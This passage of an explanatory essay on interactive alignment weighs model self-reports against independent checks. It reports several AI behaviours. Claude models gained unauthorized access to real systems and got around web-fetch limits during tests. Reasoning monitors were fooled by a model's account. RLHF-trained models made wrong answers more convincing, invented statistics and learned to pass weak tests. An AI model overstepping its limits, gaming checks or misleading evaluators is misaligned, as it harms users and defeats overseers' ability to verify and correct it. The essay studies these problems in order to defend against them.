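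The same reasoning applies to some problems in interactive alignment. A model can't learn in training which card a particular traveller's employer wants them to use, but a payment system can store and enforce that rule.

However, Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with people who misuse a well-behaved model, whereas here the user means well and the model may be at fault. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also exclude over-reliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, which is the case closest to a user accepting a wrong answer, and say that it makes sense to study the models for that problem.

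O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its context, and that blanket statements don't help anyone decide where a given measure belongs. Rules about payment cards differ between users and are easy to enforce from outside the model, so they belong in the system. Every user needs honest reporting, and no interface can fully enforce it, so developers have to train it into the model.

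### When the model is the only witness

Many interactive alignment tools have the model describe its own work by restating the request, proposing a plan, summarising its code or explaining its answer. This works well for honest misunderstandings. If the model has read "convenient" as "closest airport", a restatement will probably reveal the mistake. But a model that leaves something out of its work may also leave it out of the description. Experiments with planted hints have shown that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer.

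Developers have also trusted a model's account too much. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Based on the models' written reasoning, the company attributed this to their belief that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

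Anthropic's researchers later reran the most serious case from several points, changing the evidence the model saw each time. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief predicted its behavior poorly.

Anthropic also tested automated monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitors caught the other cases they were tested on but would have missed the most serious one, because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A second model therefore provides little independent evidence if it relies on the first model's account.

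Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But its researchers had the full reasoning and could rerun the model as often as they liked, while users of Claude see at most a summary of the reasoning.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A model can mislead people without intending to deceive them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make a model's account misleading.

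In one kind of task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. People then judged the outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could write and run tests.

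| What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers predicted to convince careful evaluators | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers predicted to please chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that passed two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised people's approval by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three versions, but barely changed how often the models were right. The students were not careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

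Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the student's tests. They were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so students had to rely more on testing. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more persuasive evidence. One answer about academic publishing included made-up statistics, and the person judging it cited them as a reason to agree.

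The programming result is less about human feedback than the paper's title suggests. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train on, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this reward because students mostly wrote simple tests too. The model became good at passing simple tests, which is not very surprising, but the experiment also shows that training on a weak check can teach a model to defeat similar checks it has never seen.

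The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current products. Changes to training also partly fixed the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a marketplace test set, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading someone with true statements. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how preference data can make a model agree with users uncritically.

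These findings are a problem for any interface that relies on the user's impression of an answer. If training has made wrong answers look right, a clearer layout won't make them easier to catch.

### Checks that don't depend on the model's honesty

Some checks produce the same result whether or not the model is honest. Examples include running a program against a test and applying fixed translation rules, like those that exposed the "STS" mistake in Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet tool.

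Suppose an AI produces 20 wrong outputs. Ten are honest errors, and the AI's account often gives some sign of them. The other ten are concealed, meaning its account gives no sign of them, whether or not the concealment is deliberate.

| Check | Honest errors caught | Concealed errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report that reveals 70% of honest errors | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 13 |
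| Independent check that catches 70% of all errors | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 |

Using both checks is better still. If they miss honest errors independently, about one honest error and three concealed ones will get through on average. Self-reports are therefore still useful, especially since they take little effort to read.

Even a much better self-report, one that revealed 90% of honest errors, would catch fewer errors than the independent check if the AI concealed more than 22% of all errors. Users can't easily tell when concealment has passed that point. If they learn of errors only when the AI admits them, the self-reports look perfect because users never see the errors left out.

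The distinction between self-reports and independent checks is useful, but many checks are a mixture of the two:

| Check | What doesn't depend on the model's honesty | What still might |
|---|---|---|
| Running a test | Whether the program passes | Which tests to run, if the model writes them |
| Translating code by fixed rules | What the code does | Whether the user gets to see all of the code |
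| Opening a source | What the source says | Which sources the model chose |
| Using a proof checker | Whether the proof is valid | Whether the formal statement is the right one, if the model writes it |
| Looking at the airline's confirmation | The flight and the price | Whether the agent did anything else |

Suppose a coding agent writes a test for weekly tasks in the to-do app, runs it, and reports that everything passed. The user is trusting the agent to choose a good test, run it, and report the result. An interface can run the test itself and show the result, which leaves only the choice of test to the agent. The user can help with that choice by supplying an example with dates.

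Interfaces could make more checks independent in this way. For example, when an AI quotes a passage the user provided, a simple program can search the passage for the exact words and mark any quotation it can't find. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, this would catch invented quotations but miss real sentences taken out of context, which their models also used to defend wrong answers.

### What independent checks miss

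A 70% catch rate for concealed errors is optimistic if the check resembles one the developer used in training. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study passed simple tests more often because training had rewarded that. If the independent check in the example caught only 40% of the concealed errors, it would miss nine of the 20 instead of six. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some checks out of training, and users can choose test cases after they receive the program.

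Rare mistakes are also hard to catch. If a program gives the wrong answer for 5% of inputs, testing three random inputs has a 14% chance of revealing the problem, and it takes 45 to reach 90%. People tend to test simple inputs, which may miss a mistake that occurs only with large numbers. A computer can try thousands of inputs, but someone has to give it a way to recognise right answers.

Independent checks can't find violations of a requirement nobody stated, and a check on the output can miss what an agent did along the way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or worked around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents.

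If an agent gets around a restriction to collect some figures, the figures may still be accurate, so the user would need a record of the agent's actions to discover what it did. A record kept by the browser or the website is better evidence than the agent's own summary. Approving a plan in advance might not help, because the agent may not know about the restriction until it reaches it. A user asked to approve every step would soon stop paying close attention.

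Limiting what the agent can do is more reliable, but only if the limits work. In some of Anthropic's cases, Claude got around limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This change to the scaffold works whatever the model is inclined to do, but it also rules out any test that needs the live web, and it would make a shopping agent useless.

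An interface can make a misaligned model safer by limiting what the model can do, but this also makes the model less useful. The trade-off is acceptable if users rarely need the forbidden actions, such as paying with an unfamiliar card. It is much less attractive when the dangerous action is the one the user wants done.

### Opaque models

Opacity is often easier to tolerate than misalignment, because a user who doesn't understand a model can still rely on a program it wrote if the program has passed good tests.

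Opacity matters more when the user cares about something the output doesn't show. A list of cheap hotels doesn't show whether the model guessed that the user was poor. Opacity also makes it hard to predict what a model will do next. If an agent misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, a user who gives it 100 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A user who can't see inside the agent has little other evidence, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is safe to leave unsupervised.

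Making a model less opaque doesn't make it aligned. Transparency helps only if the user can then stop the agent, reverse its actions or use something else.

Reading a model's internal state doesn't always reveal misalignment either. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, the kind of tool behind Chen and colleagues' dashboard, on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger. Given a flawed program and a sound one from that model, the probe picked out the flawed one 99.3% of the time. On the model from Wen and colleagues' own programming experiment, it did little better than guessing.

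One possible explanation is that this model had no internal sign of deception for the probe to find. Training had favored programs that passed simple tests, and the model may not have distinguished those from correct programs. If so, harder tests would have helped the students more than better access to the model's internal state.

### Are the three gulfs impossible to bridge?

Norman thought that good design could bridge his two gulfs, but Terry and colleagues write that their three may be impossible to bridge fully for sufficiently advanced AI, even in theory. They give a different reason for each gulf without proving any of them, and some of the reasons are stronger than others.

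For specification, the paper's reason is that a very general system may be unable to tell users everything it can do. This is probably true, but it is also true of ordinary computers, which people use without a complete list of their capabilities. Users need to know whether the system can do the task in front of them. That is still difficult when a system can't detect its own limits and confidently attempts something it can't do.

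Terry and colleagues point out that even experts can't interpret the workings of modern neural networks, and that changing this would take enormous advances. This is a reason to expect the process gulf to last for some time, but it doesn't show that the gulf is impossible to bridge in theory. Control also doesn't always require interpreting the network. A traveller, for example, can decide which payment card an AI agent uses without knowing anything about its weights.

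Validation is the most serious case. As systems become more capable than their users, Terry and colleagues expect that it may become impossible to close the gap completely for many combinations of user and task. But the difficulty of checking an answer doesn't depend only on how capable the system is. If an AI finds that 2,021 is 43 × 47 by a method nobody understands, anyone can still confirm it by multiplying. No method can decide, for every possible program, whether it is correct, but a user can accept only programs that come with a proof of correctness and have a computer check the proof. This would reject some correct programs, but it would work however capable the system was.

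Terry and colleagues' validation gulf also includes understanding the output, and a proof checker doesn't help users understand it, as mathematicians found with OpenAI's Lean proofs. That may not matter to a user who only wants to run a program, but it probably will to someone who has to explain a decision to a patient or a court.

The gulf is likely to be widest for questions whose answers nobody can check quickly, such as whether to accept a job offer or how to reform a country's pensions. The results may take years to appear, and even then nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. In the meantime, users have to judge the advice largely by the arguments for it. More capable systems may give better advice, but they can also argue more persuasively for bad advice, and training them on users' approval could make good and bad advice harder to tell apart.
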